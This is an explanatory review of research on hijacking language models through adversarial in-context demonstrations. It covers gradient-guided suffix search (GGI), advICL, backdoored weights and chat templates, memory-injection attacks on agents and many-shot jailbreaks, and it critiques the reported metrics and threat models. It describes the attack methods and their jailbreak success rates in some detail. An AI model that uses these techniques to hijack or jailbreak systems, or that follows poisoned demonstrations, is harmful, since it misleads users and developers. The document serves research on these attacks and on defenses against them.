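# Hijacking language models through adversarial in-context demonstrations

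## Examples in prompts and who can tamper with them

A large language model continues a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using the probability it computes for each possible next token. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, the model will often apply the same pattern to a new case. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Developers use in-context learning because writing four examples is much less work than training a model on thousands.

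In 2023 Yao Qiang, Xiangyu Zhou and Dongxiao Zhu showed that attackers can also exploit these examples. They used an optimization procedure to find a few tokens, added them to the examples in a prompt, and got open language models to return an answer of the attacker's choosing, largely regardless of what the user had asked. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Revised versions of the paper followed in 2024 and 2025, each with a different description of the attacker.

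### The parts of a prompt

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates in-context learning with three very short movie reviews. The table shows them after an instruction that the paper's own prompt does not include.

| Part | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | `I` | Label each review Positive or Negative. |
| First demonstration | `S(x_1, y_1)` | Input: Terrible acting. Sentiment: Negative |
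| Second demonstration | `S(x_2, y_2)` | Input: A great film. Sentiment: Positive |
| Query | `S(x_Q, _)` | Input: Fantastic movie! Sentiment: |

A competent model continues the last line with "Positive". A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example with an input `x` and its label `y`. This prompt has two, so it is a 2-shot prompt. The query is the user's own input, and its label is left blank for the model to fill in.

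Qiang, Zhou and Zhu write the whole prompt as `p = [I; C; S(x_Q, _)]`. `S` is the template that turns an input and a label into a line of text, and `C` is the list of demonstrations, `S(x_1, y_1)` to `S(x_N, y_N)`. In a classification task, the prediction is the label to which the model assigns the highest probability after `p`. An attacker therefore only needs to push one label's probability above the others, rather than control everything the model might write.

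In many applications the user types only `x_Q`. A developer, or software acting for the developer, supplies `I` and `C`, which the user may never see.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Older attacks on text classifiers alter the query. Swapping a letter or substituting a near-synonym in a review flips the predicted label for that review only. An attacker who can edit the instruction can write a command there. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a way to do this with open models. The attacker edits the chat template, a script that arranges system instructions and user text into the format a model expects, so that it inserts an extra instruction after the system prompt.

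Other attacks happen earlier, during training. Kandpal and colleagues studied backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the query contains a chosen word or phrase, the trigger. Their attacker is a model provider who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on ordinary examples mixed with examples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. A penalty on changes to the weights helps preserve the model's other abilities. Users then write their own instructions and demonstrations, which the provider can't foresee, so the backdoor has to work with many different prompts. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the backdoor produced the attacker's label on more than 90% of triggered queries with each of 12 prompt formats that the fine-tuning had not used.

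The demonstrations are also a tempting target because one altered set precedes every later query. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered only the demonstrations. Their method, advICL, ranks the words in the demonstrations by importance. For each word, it tries inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or substituting another word, and keeps the edit that most reduces the probability of the correct answer. Each edited demonstration must stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a standard similarity score, and its label stays the same.

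Wang and colleagues worked in what they call a black-box setting, where the attacker sees only a model's outputs. With white-box access, an attacker can also compute the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would move the output. Their version of black-box access is fairly generous, since the attacker can read the model's numerical scores for the next token, which not every service reveals. They counted an attack as successful when the model classified a query correctly with the unaltered demonstrations but incorrectly with the edited ones. For LLaMA-7B on DBpedia, a 14-way topic classification task, the success rate was 59.39% with one demonstration and 97.72% with eight. On movie reviews with eight demonstrations, it was only 56.42%.

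The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. An untargeted attacker wants the model to label positive reviews "Negative" and negative reviews "Positive", while an attacker targeting "Negative" wants that label for every review, including those that really are negative. With only two labels, both attackers want the same answer for a positive review, because "Negative" is the only wrong one, so their goals differ only on negative reviews.

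The In-Context Attack, from October 2023, fills the prompt with demonstrations in which harmful requests receive compliant answers, and then adds a harmful query. Anyone who read the prompt would notice the attack. Later attacks use far more demonstrations. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies them over a multi-turn conversation with no access to the model's internals. As the demonstrations accumulate, the model's internal representation of the same harmful query drifts toward the region it associates with harmless queries.

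The 2023 paper by Qiang, Zhou and Zhu added a target output, an answer that the attacker picks in advance and wants regardless of the query. It also replaced misspellings and word swaps with adversarial suffixes, which are one or a few tokens that the attacker attaches to the demonstrations. A gradient-based search called greedy gradient-guided injection (GGI) selects these tokens. The labels stay correct and the query needs no trigger. Wang and colleagues' attack had both of these properties six months earlier, but the 2023 paper was the first to combine them with adversarial suffixes and a chosen answer.

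ICLAttack followed in January 2024 and complicates the claim about triggers. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies the backdoor idea to demonstrations, without any fine-tuning. In one variant, the attacker adds a harmless sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", to some of the negative demonstrations and leaves their labels correct. The model learns to associate the sentence with the negative label, so it classifies a query containing the sentence as negative. In the other variant, the trigger is the template. The attacker writes some of the negative demonstrations in a different format from the rest, then puts the user's query in that same format without changing the user's words.

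ICLAttack's sentence variant relies on triggers in the user's query, but its template variant works on any query once the attacker controls the formatting. The 2025 version of the hijacking paper distinguishes its method from ICLAttack on the ground that ICLAttack relies on such triggers, which is an overstatement for the template variant. Using that variant, Zhao and colleagues got OPT-13B, a 2022 model from Meta, to assign the target label to every test review with a different true label, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.04% to 90.17%. They tested models of up to 180 billion parameters, far larger than any in the hijacking paper.

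| Attack | What the attacker alters | Labels in the demonstrations | Change to the query | Chosen answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Letters and words in demonstrations | Unchanged | None | No |
| Kandpal and colleagues, 2023 | Training data, and so the weights | The user's own | Trigger word | Yes |
| In-Context Attack, 2023 | Whole demonstrations | Harmful answers | None | No, any harmful answer counts |
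| Qiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2023 | Suffixes on demonstrations | Unchanged | None | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024, sentence variant | A sentence in some demonstrations | Unchanged | Trigger sentence | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024, template variant | The format of some demonstrations | Unchanged | New format around it | Yes |

### Hijacking and jailbreaking

The last column of the table shows how hijacking differs from jailbreaking. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) define a hijacking attack as one that forces a specific output. A jailbreak succeeds if it draws any unsafe response from a model that should have refused. They compare hijacking to targeted attacks on image classifiers, and jailbreaking to untargeted ones. An attack is both if the specific output it forces is unsafe.

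Anwar and colleagues also call the 2023 paper the only earlier work they know of on hijacking during in-context learning. Whether that is true depends on whether backdoors count as hijacking, because Kandpal and colleagues had also forced a chosen label, though only on queries containing the trigger.

Their own work shows that an attacker may need to alter very little, at least in a toy setting. They studied a single-layer linear transformer, a simplified model that learns to predict a number from numerical demonstrations, and proved that replacing one demonstration can force any prediction. The model's prediction is a sum in which each demonstration contributes a term proportional to its label. An attacker who knows the query can therefore fix the input of one demonstration and solve a single equation for the label that produces the desired prediction. Language models are not linear, so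 the proof doesn't carry over to them. The toy attack is also easier in one respect, because the attacker tailors the replacement to a known query, whereas Qiang, Zhou and Zhu needed suffixes that would work on queries the attacker had never seen.

By this definition, the 2025 version of their paper covers both kinds of attack. In its classification experiments, the attacker forces the model to output a chosen label, which is hijacking. In its experiments with harmful requests, the attack succeeds if the model produces harmful content instead of refusing, which is jailbreaking. The paper, however, describes both as hijacked in-context learning.

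### Three versions, three attackers

The first version of the paper lists three authors, Qiang, Zhou and Zhu. Later versions add authors and change their order, but other researchers mostly still cite "Qiang et al. (2023)". A master's thesis with the same title, *Hijacking Large Language Models Via Adversarial Incontext Learning* (Qiang, 2024), was written at Wayne State University with Zhu as adviser. Its abstract criticizes earlier attacks for being easy to detect, relying on external models or not being specific to in-context learning. The abstract of the paper's 2025 version replaces the criticism about external models with one about triggers in the user's input.

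The description of the attacker changed more. In 2023 the attacker is an "adversarial user". Taken literally, this is the least convincing of the three descriptions, because a person who writes the whole prompt gains nothing by tricking the model into mislabeling their own movie review. An adversarial user would have a motive in a jailbreak, or if their text could end up among the demonstrations in someone else's prompt.

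The second possibility has since become more realistic. Some AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) save records of past interactions and retrieve the most relevant ones as demonstrations for new queries. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents an attack in which an ordinary user plants malicious records just by sending queries, and the agent later retrieves them when a query contains a particular term. *InjecMEM* (2026) needs only one interaction to steer later answers to a pre-specified output, using text that the attacker has optimized to keep working in varied contexts. This closely resembles the 2023 attack, although the text enters through the agent's memory. The original scenario is still not fully realistic, because GGI needs gradients, which an ordinary user of a closed commercial model does not have.

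Work from 2024 instead assumes an attacker who alters demonstrations provided by the system or the user, which is more plausible. *ICLShield* (2025) names agent systems and shared prompt templates as settings where users may lack full control over the demonstrations. A developer who copies a template from a public collection, for example, is trusting whoever wrote it. Attackers can also exploit retrieval, since many applications pull demonstrations from a database that outsiders can sometimes add to.

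But an attacker with that kind of access may not need optimized tokens. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that if every demonstration carries the same label, models of up to 8 billion parameters will give that label to the query as well. This attack requires control over which demonstrations the prompt includes, but no access to the model. The remaining advantage of adversarial suffixes would then be stealth, because they can leave the labels correct and varied and so pass a simple label check that would catch a set of demonstrations all labeled "Negative".

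The 2025 version makes the attacker a "model publisher" with full access to gradients, who appends the suffixes to demonstrations that users can't see. This explains where the gradients come from, but not why someone who controls the weights would attack through the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues had already shown that a provider can put a backdoor directly into a model, where it works even if users write all their own demonstrations. A poisoned prompt, by contrast, is gone as soon as the user replaces the demonstrations. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studies inserting backdoors through sparse weight edits, across 18 models of up to 31.3 billion parameters.

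Tampering with the prompt can have advantages for an attacker over tampering with the weights. It leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the originals won't reveal it. It can also outlast a cleanup of the weights. Kandpal and colleagues removed their backdoors with as few as 500 steps of further fine-tuning, which would not delete a suffix from a prompt, though it might make the suffix less effective. And the person who distributes a model is often not the one who trained it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a redistributor who changes only the chat template inside the downloadable file. The template adds the attacker's instructions to the prompt when a trigger phrase appears, and otherwise behaves like the original.

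That last case supports the idea that a prompt's publisher could be the attacker, but it also shows a much simpler attack, in which the redistributor writes the directives as instructions without a gradient search. There is little reason to keep the labels correct or the suffixes short if users really can't see the demonstrations, and users who can see them might notice a stray token at the end of a movie review. Correct labels and short suffixes seem most useful against an automated filter or a developer who skims the template before using it.

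*BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) assumes an attacker with almost the opposite access. This attacker knows the task and can alter the inputs of demonstrations while keeping their labels, but has no access to the model's parameters. The demonstrations arrive one at a time, and the attacker can change only the current one. The method calculates its edits from gradients, so the attacker would presumably need a stand-in model to compute them. For the 2023 attack, the most plausible attacker may be a mixture of these, someone who supplies demonstrations for an application built on an open model and can download the model's weights to run the search.

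## How the adversarial tokens are found and what they do

An attacker who can edit the demonstrations still has to decide which tokens to add. Qiang, Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, treat that choice as a minimization problem. They attach a suffix `δ_i` to the input of each demonstration and leave its label alone, so the list of demonstrations becomes

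`C' = [S(x_1 + δ_1, y_1); ...; S(x_N + δ_N, y_N)]`

and the altered prompt is `p' = [I; C'; S(x_Q, _)]`. If `y_T` is the target output, the attacker looks for the suffixes that minimize

`L = −log P(y_T | p')`

This loss is zero when the model is certain to output the target, and it grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero.

The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, so he or she uses a few training queries instead. Qiang and colleagues used two for movie reviews and four for news articles and harmful requests. Their pseudocode handles only one query, so it doesn't show how to combine the losses from several, though the usual method is to add them.

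### Searching with gradients

Trying every possible token would take too long. LLaMA-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so eight one-token suffixes allow about 256,000 single replacements, and testing each one means running the model again. GGI uses gradients to shorten the list:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each suffix token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which estimates how much the loss would change if that token took the current one's place.
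2. It keeps the `k` most promising replacements for each suffix.
3. It draws a random batch from these and runs the model on each candidate prompt to get the true loss.
4. It keeps the best candidate and starts again from the new prompt.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one word for another is a large change. The random draw helps keep the search from getting stuck on a mediocre set of suffixes that no single replacement improves.

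Most of this method comes from earlier work. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to rank replacement tokens, to find prompts that draw out what a model learned in training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) added the random batch and used the search, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), to find suffixes for harmful requests. GGI moves the suffixes from the query to the demonstrations.

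The details of GGI changed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 pseudocode, each candidate changes one randomly chosen suffix, much as in GCG. The 2025 pseudocode picks the best replacement for each demonstration separately and then applies them all at once, which is riskier because two replacements that each help alone may not help together. The 2023 pseudocode also mistakenly uses the query's true answer in place of the target, an error Qiang and colleagues later corrected. The 2025 version gives no values for `k`, the batch size or the number of rounds, so readers can't tell how much computation the attack needed.

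### A worked example

This example uses the two demonstrations from the earlier movie-review prompt, with invented numbers and suffixes. The attacker wants the answer "Positive", and the training query is "Two hours of my life gone", which a competent model labels "Negative".

| Stage | Suffix after "Terrible acting." | Suffix after "A great film." | P(Positive) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ! | ! | 0.10 | 2.30 |
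| After round 1 | ! | lamp | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| After round 2 | Tuesday | lamp | 0.80 | 0.22 |

In round 1, the gradient ranks "copper" as the best replacement for the second suffix, but when the search runs the model with "copper", the target's probability drops to 0.08. "Lamp" ranks lower but raises the probability to 0.35, so the search keeps "lamp". The model still answers "Negative" because that label has most of the remaining probability.

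The attacker computes new gradients in round 2 because the best choice for one suffix depends on the other. Adding "Tuesday" raises "Positive" to 0.80 and flips the answer. The first demonstration now reads "Terrible acting. Tuesday", still with the label "Negative". The attacker then keeps both suffixes fixed and hopes they work on queries that weren't used in the search.

### How the experiments worked

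For sentiment, Qiang and colleagues used SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, two collections of movie reviews, with "positive" as the target. For topic classification, they used AG News, whose articles fall into four classes (world, sports, business and technology), with "technology" as the target. Across the versions, they tested GPT2-XL (2019), OPT-2.7b and OPT-6.7b (2022), LLaMA-7b, LLaMA-13b and Vicuna (2023), and LLaMA3.1-8b (2024). Each classification test used 1,000 queries. They drew the demonstrations at random five times and averaged the results.

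The 2025 version of the paper compares GGI with three other attacks. Square resamples a subset of the suffix tokens and keeps the values with the lowest loss, without using gradients. Greedy picks the token that reduces the loss most at each step. TextAttack imitates typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbors on the keyboard, which makes it similar to the attack by Wang and colleagues. TextAttack only tries to make the model answer incorrectly, so a comparison based on whether the model gives the attacker's chosen answer puts it at a disadvantage.

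Qiang and colleagues report that the Greedy baseline's loss went up and down and never reached the minimum. This is puzzling, because a search that always takes the token with the largest reduction in loss should never increase the loss on a fixed training query. The version they ran may have tested only a sample of the vocabulary. If so, GGI's lead over Greedy is weaker evidence that gradients help than it seems.

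### Results on reviews and news

With 8 shots on SST-2, GGI reduced LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative reviews from 81.0% to 0.0%. In the same setting, three older models answered "positive" to almost every review. They labeled every positive review correctly, but accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.0% to 0.0% for GPT2-XL, from 93.0% to 0.2% for OPT-6.7b and from 92.4% to 0.0% for LLaMA-7b.

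Qiang and colleagues' attack didn't always work this well. On Rotten Tomatoes with 2 shots, it lowered accuracy on negative reviews only from 91.9% to 87.8% for LLaMA3.1-8b, the newest model in that test. In a 4-shot test on LLaMA-13b, plain greedy search was more effective than GGI, leaving accuracy on negative reviews at 3.0% compared with 13.4%.

The paper also reports an attack success rate, which is harder to interpret. Its formula divides an indicator for "the model gave the target output with the altered prompt" by an indicator for "the model was right with the clean prompt". Read literally, this divides by zero whenever the model was wrong with the clean prompt. The 2025 version adds that the target must differ from the true label, which would exclude positive reviews, but its figures for GPT2-XL are the same as in the 2023 version.

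Those figures fit a simpler definition, the share of all test queries that receive the target output, including queries for which the target is correct. The 2023 version included a baseline that adds random tokens. With this baseline, GPT2-XL with 8 shots on SST-2 correctly classified 96.4% of positive reviews and 60.2% of negative ones. At most 39.8% of the negative reviews could have been labeled "positive", but Qiang and colleagues report a success rate of 68.2%. The simpler definition would give about 68.1%, the average of 96.4% and 39.8%.

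By this definition, a perfect classifier under no attack would score 50% on an even mix of positive and negative reviews and 25% on an even mix of the four news topics. These are the baselines for the rates in the table, which Qiang and colleagues reported in 2025 with 8 shots.

| Model | SST-2, GGI | SST-2, best other attack | AG News, GGI | AG News, best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (2019) | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 87.3% |
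| LLaMA-7b (2023) | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Vicuna (2023) | 99.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaMA-13b (2023) | 100% | 100% | 65.6% | 19.7% |

GGI's advantage is clearest on AG News, where the other attacks barely affected the LLaMA models. With 4 shots on LLaMA-7b, GGI reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 0.0% on world news, from 66.6% to 0.0% on business and from 96.8% to 20.0% on sports, while accuracy on technology rose from 49.0% to 98.0%. GGI failed on Vicuna, however, where its rate of 15.0% was below what a perfect classifier would score without any attack.

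The GPT2-XL results are less impressive than they look because the model already tended to answer "positive". With two clean demonstrations from SST-2, it got 94.7% of positive reviews right but only 52.2% of negative ones. Random tokens alone cut accuracy on negative reviews to 8.1%. By the paper's measure, they had a success rate of 94.5%, compared with 99.4% for GGI. The 2025 version omits the random baseline from the corresponding table, which makes it harder to see how little optimization added on this model. The LLaMA-7b results are better evidence for GGI, which had a success rate of 97.7%, compared with only 28.0% for random tokens.

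### Model size and the number of demonstrations

Qiang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack better. Their cleanest comparison is between OPT-2.7b and OPT-6.7b. On AG News, GGI's success rate was much higher for the smaller model, with both 4 and 8 shots. On movie reviews, size mattered mostly for the weaker attacks. With 4 shots on SST-2, Square reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 0.0% for OPT-2.7b but only to 72.2% for OPT-6.7b, while GGI reduced it to 0.0% and 2.0%. The LLaMA results are mixed. GGI's success rate was lower for LLaMA-13b than for LLaMA-7b on AG News, but higher on Rotten Tomatoes with 2 shots (95.2% against 90.7%).

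The comparison between GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7b is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in age and training data. Vicuna, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, resisted GGI far better on AG News than either LLaMA model did, which suggests that training can matter more than size.

The paper also reports that more demonstrations make a model easier to hijack. On SST-2, the attack's success rate against Vicuna rises from 65.3% with 2 shots to 82.6% with 4 and 99.6% with 8. On AG News, however, the rate against LLaMA-7b falls slightly, from 82.8% with 4 shots to 77.9% with 8. A bigger problem is that the experiment can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more adversarial tokens, because each added demonstration brings its own suffix. An 8-shot prompt has four times as many places for adversarial tokens as a 2-shot prompt.

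### Jailbreak results

Qiang and colleagues tested jailbreaking with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set introduced by Zou and colleagues. On LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct, a 2024 model, the success rate was 2.2% with no demonstrations, and GGI raised it to 28.6% with 2 shots and 62.0% with 4. On Mistral with 2 shots, another method reached 93.7% and GGI reached 90.5%, although the text of the 2025 version describes GGI as the strongest attack throughout.

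The rise on LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct combines the effect of demonstrations that show a model complying with harmful requests, as in the In-Context Attack, with the effect of the suffixes GGI adds to them. Without suffixes, the effect of such demonstrations varies a lot by model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried the In-Context Attack with twenty demonstrations on 50 AdvBench requests. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, which was true of 40% of the replies from Vicuna-7B and none of those from Llama 2-7B.

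Qiang and colleagues use this same kind of test, which counts a reply as harmful if it contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. Nonsense and off-topic replies therefore count too. To see how much this matters, Nguyen and colleagues also had a larger model, Qwen3-30B, judge whether each reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. Requests translated into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase test and 2.7% by the stricter judge. On Vicuna-7B, many of the replies counted as successes just translated the request back into English.

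GCG is a closer relative of GGI. Across the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it succeeded on 99 of 150 attempts (66%) by the phrase test and on 40 (27%) by the stricter judge. The rates for GGI could be inflated in a similar way, but results for another attack can't show by how much. The phrase test doesn't always give the higher rate. For the In-Context Attack on Vicuna-7B, it gave 40% and the judge gave 44%. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't check it systematically against human labels.

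The number of test queries is also unclear, because the paper gives both 1,000 and 200. AdvBench has only about 500 harmful requests, so 200 is the more plausible number of distinct queries, and five runs of 200 would make 1,000 trials. The success rates are consistent with that guess. For example, 28.6% would mean 57.2 successes in a single run of 200 queries, which is impossible, but it could be an average over five runs.

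A more serious discrepancy is that Vicuna-7b's success rate without any demonstrations is 65.0% in the 2024 version and 7.3% in the 2025 version. If the model already answers 65.0% of harmful requests without an attack, there isn't much safety training left for the attack to defeat, whereas a baseline of 7.3% makes the same attack look much more powerful. Nguyen and colleagues got 30%, 4% or 24% for unmodified requests to Vicuna-7B, depending on which of three measures they applied to the replies. That range shows how much such baselines depend on the measure, but it can't settle which of the two figures is right.

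Sampling can also change a baseline. Llama 2-7B refused all 50 unmodified requests when Nguyen and colleagues tried each one once. When they tried each one 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and the stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes.

### Do the tokens divert attention?

Qiang and colleagues suggest that the suffixes work by drawing the model's attention away from the query. A language model uses attention to move information between tokens. At each layer, several attention heads assign each earlier token a weight that determines how much of its information is brought forward. Their paper shows these weights for a 2-shot SST-2 prompt on LLaMA-7b. In the altered prompt, the two added tokens, "NULL" and "Remove", receive the largest weights when the model produces its label, and the model labels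 a review calling a film "dreary and sluggish" as positive.

The body of the paper reasonably calls this a "possible mechanism", but the abstract of the 2023 version presents distracted attention as the cause of the wrong outputs. The attention maps are illustrations and can't support that causal claim. An odd token at the end of a review might attract attention whether or not it changes the answer, and the paper doesn't show maps for random tokens that failed to hijack the model. A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the information a head takes from a token may barely change the output.

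Testing the explanation would require intervening in the model, for example by blocking attention to the suffixes and checking whether the correct label returns. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) blocked attention to GCG suffixes in the query, and the jailbreaks failed. This makes the general idea credible, although nobody has shown it for suffixes in demonstrations.

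Ordinary mistakes in demonstrations can also lower accuracy, which is another reason for caution. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models on tasks that they could solve only by working out a rule from the demonstrations, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. When one demonstration followed a different rule, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and by 58 points in the worst case.

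Jiao and colleagues measured how much attention each attention head gave to a demonstration and how much the head's output changed when that demonstration was wrong. The two were only weakly correlated. A head can attend strongly to a demonstration even if its output barely changes when the demonstration's content does, and an attention map can't show this.

When the prompt contained one wrong demonstration, switching off eight heads that scored high on both measures improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 11.12% in relative terms, while switching off eight random heads reduced it by 2.15%. In Qwen3-4B the corresponding improvement was only 0.88%, so these heads account for much less of the problem in some models than in others.

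The experiment by Jiao and colleagues used demonstrations with wrong answers and no optimized tokens, so it doesn't test the hijacking attack directly, but it does show a gap in the attention explanation. When one wrong demonstration made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to an incorrect one, 81% of the new answers followed the wrong rule, so the model had picked up something specific from the bad example. In GGI's classification prompts, every label is correct, so there is no wrong rule to pick up, and losing track of the query wouldn't explain why the model answers "positive" every time. The suffixes must also push the answer toward the target, and the attention maps don't explain how.

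## Whether the attack transfers to other prompts, tasks and models

An attacker who can't compute a closed commercial model's gradients could run GGI on an open model and hope that the suffixes also work on the closed one. Even against an open model, suffixes are more useful if they keep working after a developer changes the demonstrations or uses the prompt on different data. Researchers call all of these "transfer", but success at one doesn't imply success at another.

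### Other demonstrations and another dataset

Qiang and colleagues tested whether suffixes still work when the demonstrations or dataset change. They attached the same suffixes to three sets of demonstrations from SST-2 and three from Rotten Tomatoes, then tried the prompts on queries from both datasets. They report high success rates in a chart without exact figures. They conclude that tokens found on any demonstration will work in any set of demonstrations, but six sets of movie reviews are too few to support such a broad claim.

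The tokens "NULL" and "Remove", shown in the attention maps for LLaMA-7b, are an example of transfer between datasets. The search found them on Rotten Tomatoes, and they hijacked a prompt from SST-2.

However, the two datasets are similar. SST-2 takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005. Qiang and colleagues also used the same instruction, layout and label words for both datasets, so prompts built from them look the same. The experiment is therefore closer to a second test of new demonstrations than to a test of new data. Product reviews with a differently worded instruction would have been a harder test.

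The experiment also lacks a comparison with random tokens. On GPT2-XL, random tokens worked nearly as well as GGI, so a high success rate on a model like that wouldn't show that GGI had found tokens that transfer. If the chart uses the same measure as the paper's other results, a rate near 50% would mean the attack had no effect.

Qiang and colleagues don't test transfer across tasks, and there is little reason to expect it. The search minimizes the loss for one target, so suffixes that push a model toward "positive" shouldn't push it toward "technology" when the prompt contains news articles. They might still make the model worse at sorting the news, but that wouldn't be hijacking, because the attacker wouldn't be choosing the label.

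### Unseen queries

Wang and colleagues use "transferable" in another sense, to mean that altered demonstrations also work on queries the attacker hasn't seen. GGI has this goal from the start, but their original attack, advICL, edits the demonstrations to fool a model on one known query. Their transferable version, T-advICL, extends it to many queries:

1. It picks 15 queries that the model answers correctly with clean demonstrations.
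2. It shuffles them and runs advICL on each in turn, starting from the demonstrations as edited so far.
3. It keeps the new edits only if they lower accuracy across the whole group of 15 and stay close to the original text.
4. It repeats this for three rounds, after which Wang and colleagues found little further gain.

They then measured accuracy on other queries. The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B (2023) with eight demonstrations. The last column is the accuracy of a model that gives the same label every time, assuming an even mix of labels.

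| Dataset | Clean | advICL | T-advICL | Same label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 78.55% | 52.66% | 21.74% | 7.1% |
| SST-2 (2 labels) | 93.65% | 71.36% | 55.30% | 50% |
| TREC (6 question types) | 59.40% | 54.31% | 29.65% | 16.7% |
| RTE (2 labels) | 63.89% | 65.31% | 57.72% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues measure success as the relative fall in accuracy, which is 72.32% for T-advICL on DBpedia and 40.95% on SST-2. This comparison understates the SST-2 result. If the edits had made the model answer "positive" to every review, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, a relative fall of 47%, so they achieved most of the fall possible from pushing the model toward a single label. A larger fall would require the same demonstrations to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. A targeted attacker only needs to push the model toward one label, which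 may be part of the reason GGI succeeded with two training queries on movie reviews.

On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a tailored attack can succeed without its demonstrations working on other queries. advICL overturned every answer that LLaMA-7B had got right when it edited eight demonstrations separately for each query, but accuracy rose slightly when Wang and colleagues reused such demonstrations on other queries. Even T-advICL had a modest effect on RTE. Adding demonstrations had strengthened the tailored attack, but it weakened T-advICL: the relative fall was 20.05% with one demonstration, 13.83% with four and 9.66% with eight.

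### From one model to another

Qiang and colleagues also claim transfer between models in the 2023 version of the hijacking paper, and in the 2025 version they call GGI's success on several models "transferability". But they ran a new search on each model, and the 2025 version includes no test of suffixes found on one model against another. The results show that the search works on several models, but not whether the same suffixes do.

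LLaMA-7b and Vicuna would have been a convenient first test of transfer between models, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA and uses the same vocabulary. Transfer between LLaMA and GPT2-XL faces an extra obstacle because the two models divide text into tokens differently, so a suffix that is a single token for one may be several for the other.

The transfer experiments in the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper all use LLaMA-7B and change only the queries. Chu and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as evidence that adversarial demonstrations transfer well across models.

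### A toy model that one demonstration can control

Anwar and colleagues applied attacks made for one model to others, but only in the numerical setting of their theorem about linear transformers. In that setting, each demonstration has a list of 20 numbers, `x_i`, as its input and a weighted sum of those numbers, `y_i`, as its label. The weights change between prompts, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations to predict the query's label.

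For a single-layer linear transformer with `M` demonstrations, the prediction is

`(1/M) × (y_1 s_1 + y_2 s_2 + ... + y_M s_M)`

where `s_i` measures how closely the input of demonstration `i` matches the query, in a way that the model learned during training. The model multiplies each label by its match and averages the results.

Suppose four demonstrations contribute 2, 1, 3 and 2. The prediction is their average, 8/4 = 2. An attacker who wants a prediction of 100 needs the contributions to add up to 400. The first three add up to 6, so the fourth must be 394. If the fourth demonstration's match with the query is 0.5, the attacker gives it the label 788, since 0.5 × 788 = 394.

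The attack works for any target because the model has no step that detects outliers or limits the influence of any one demonstration. Anwar and colleagues prove that it works with probability 1 at every stage of training, failing only when the match is exactly zero. The attacker can also keep any nonzero label and solve for the input instead. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, has a similar weakness because its predictions are also proportional to the labels.

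The theorem doesn't describe a stealthy attack on a language model, because the example's label of 788 is easy to notice among single digits and the required label grows with the number of demonstrations. An attacker can't use an extreme label in a sentiment prompt, where the only labels are "positive" and "negative", so GGI has to influence the model through the text of the review.

### Transfer between models that differ only in their random seed

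Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same numerical task. These models don't reduce to a simple formula, so the attacks used gradients. On an 8-layer model, altering the input of one demonstration was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Attacks that altered only labels generally had to change several demonstrations.

Researchers altered the inputs of three demonstrations to hijack one model, then gave the same prompts to another. In one set of tests, the two models differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Attacks transferred well when both models had 3 layers or both had 6, but transferred progressively less well as the models grew. The same happened with attacks that altered seven labels. When the two models had different numbers of layers, attacks transferred fairly well among small and medium models,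 but attacks made on large models transferred poorly to models of every size.

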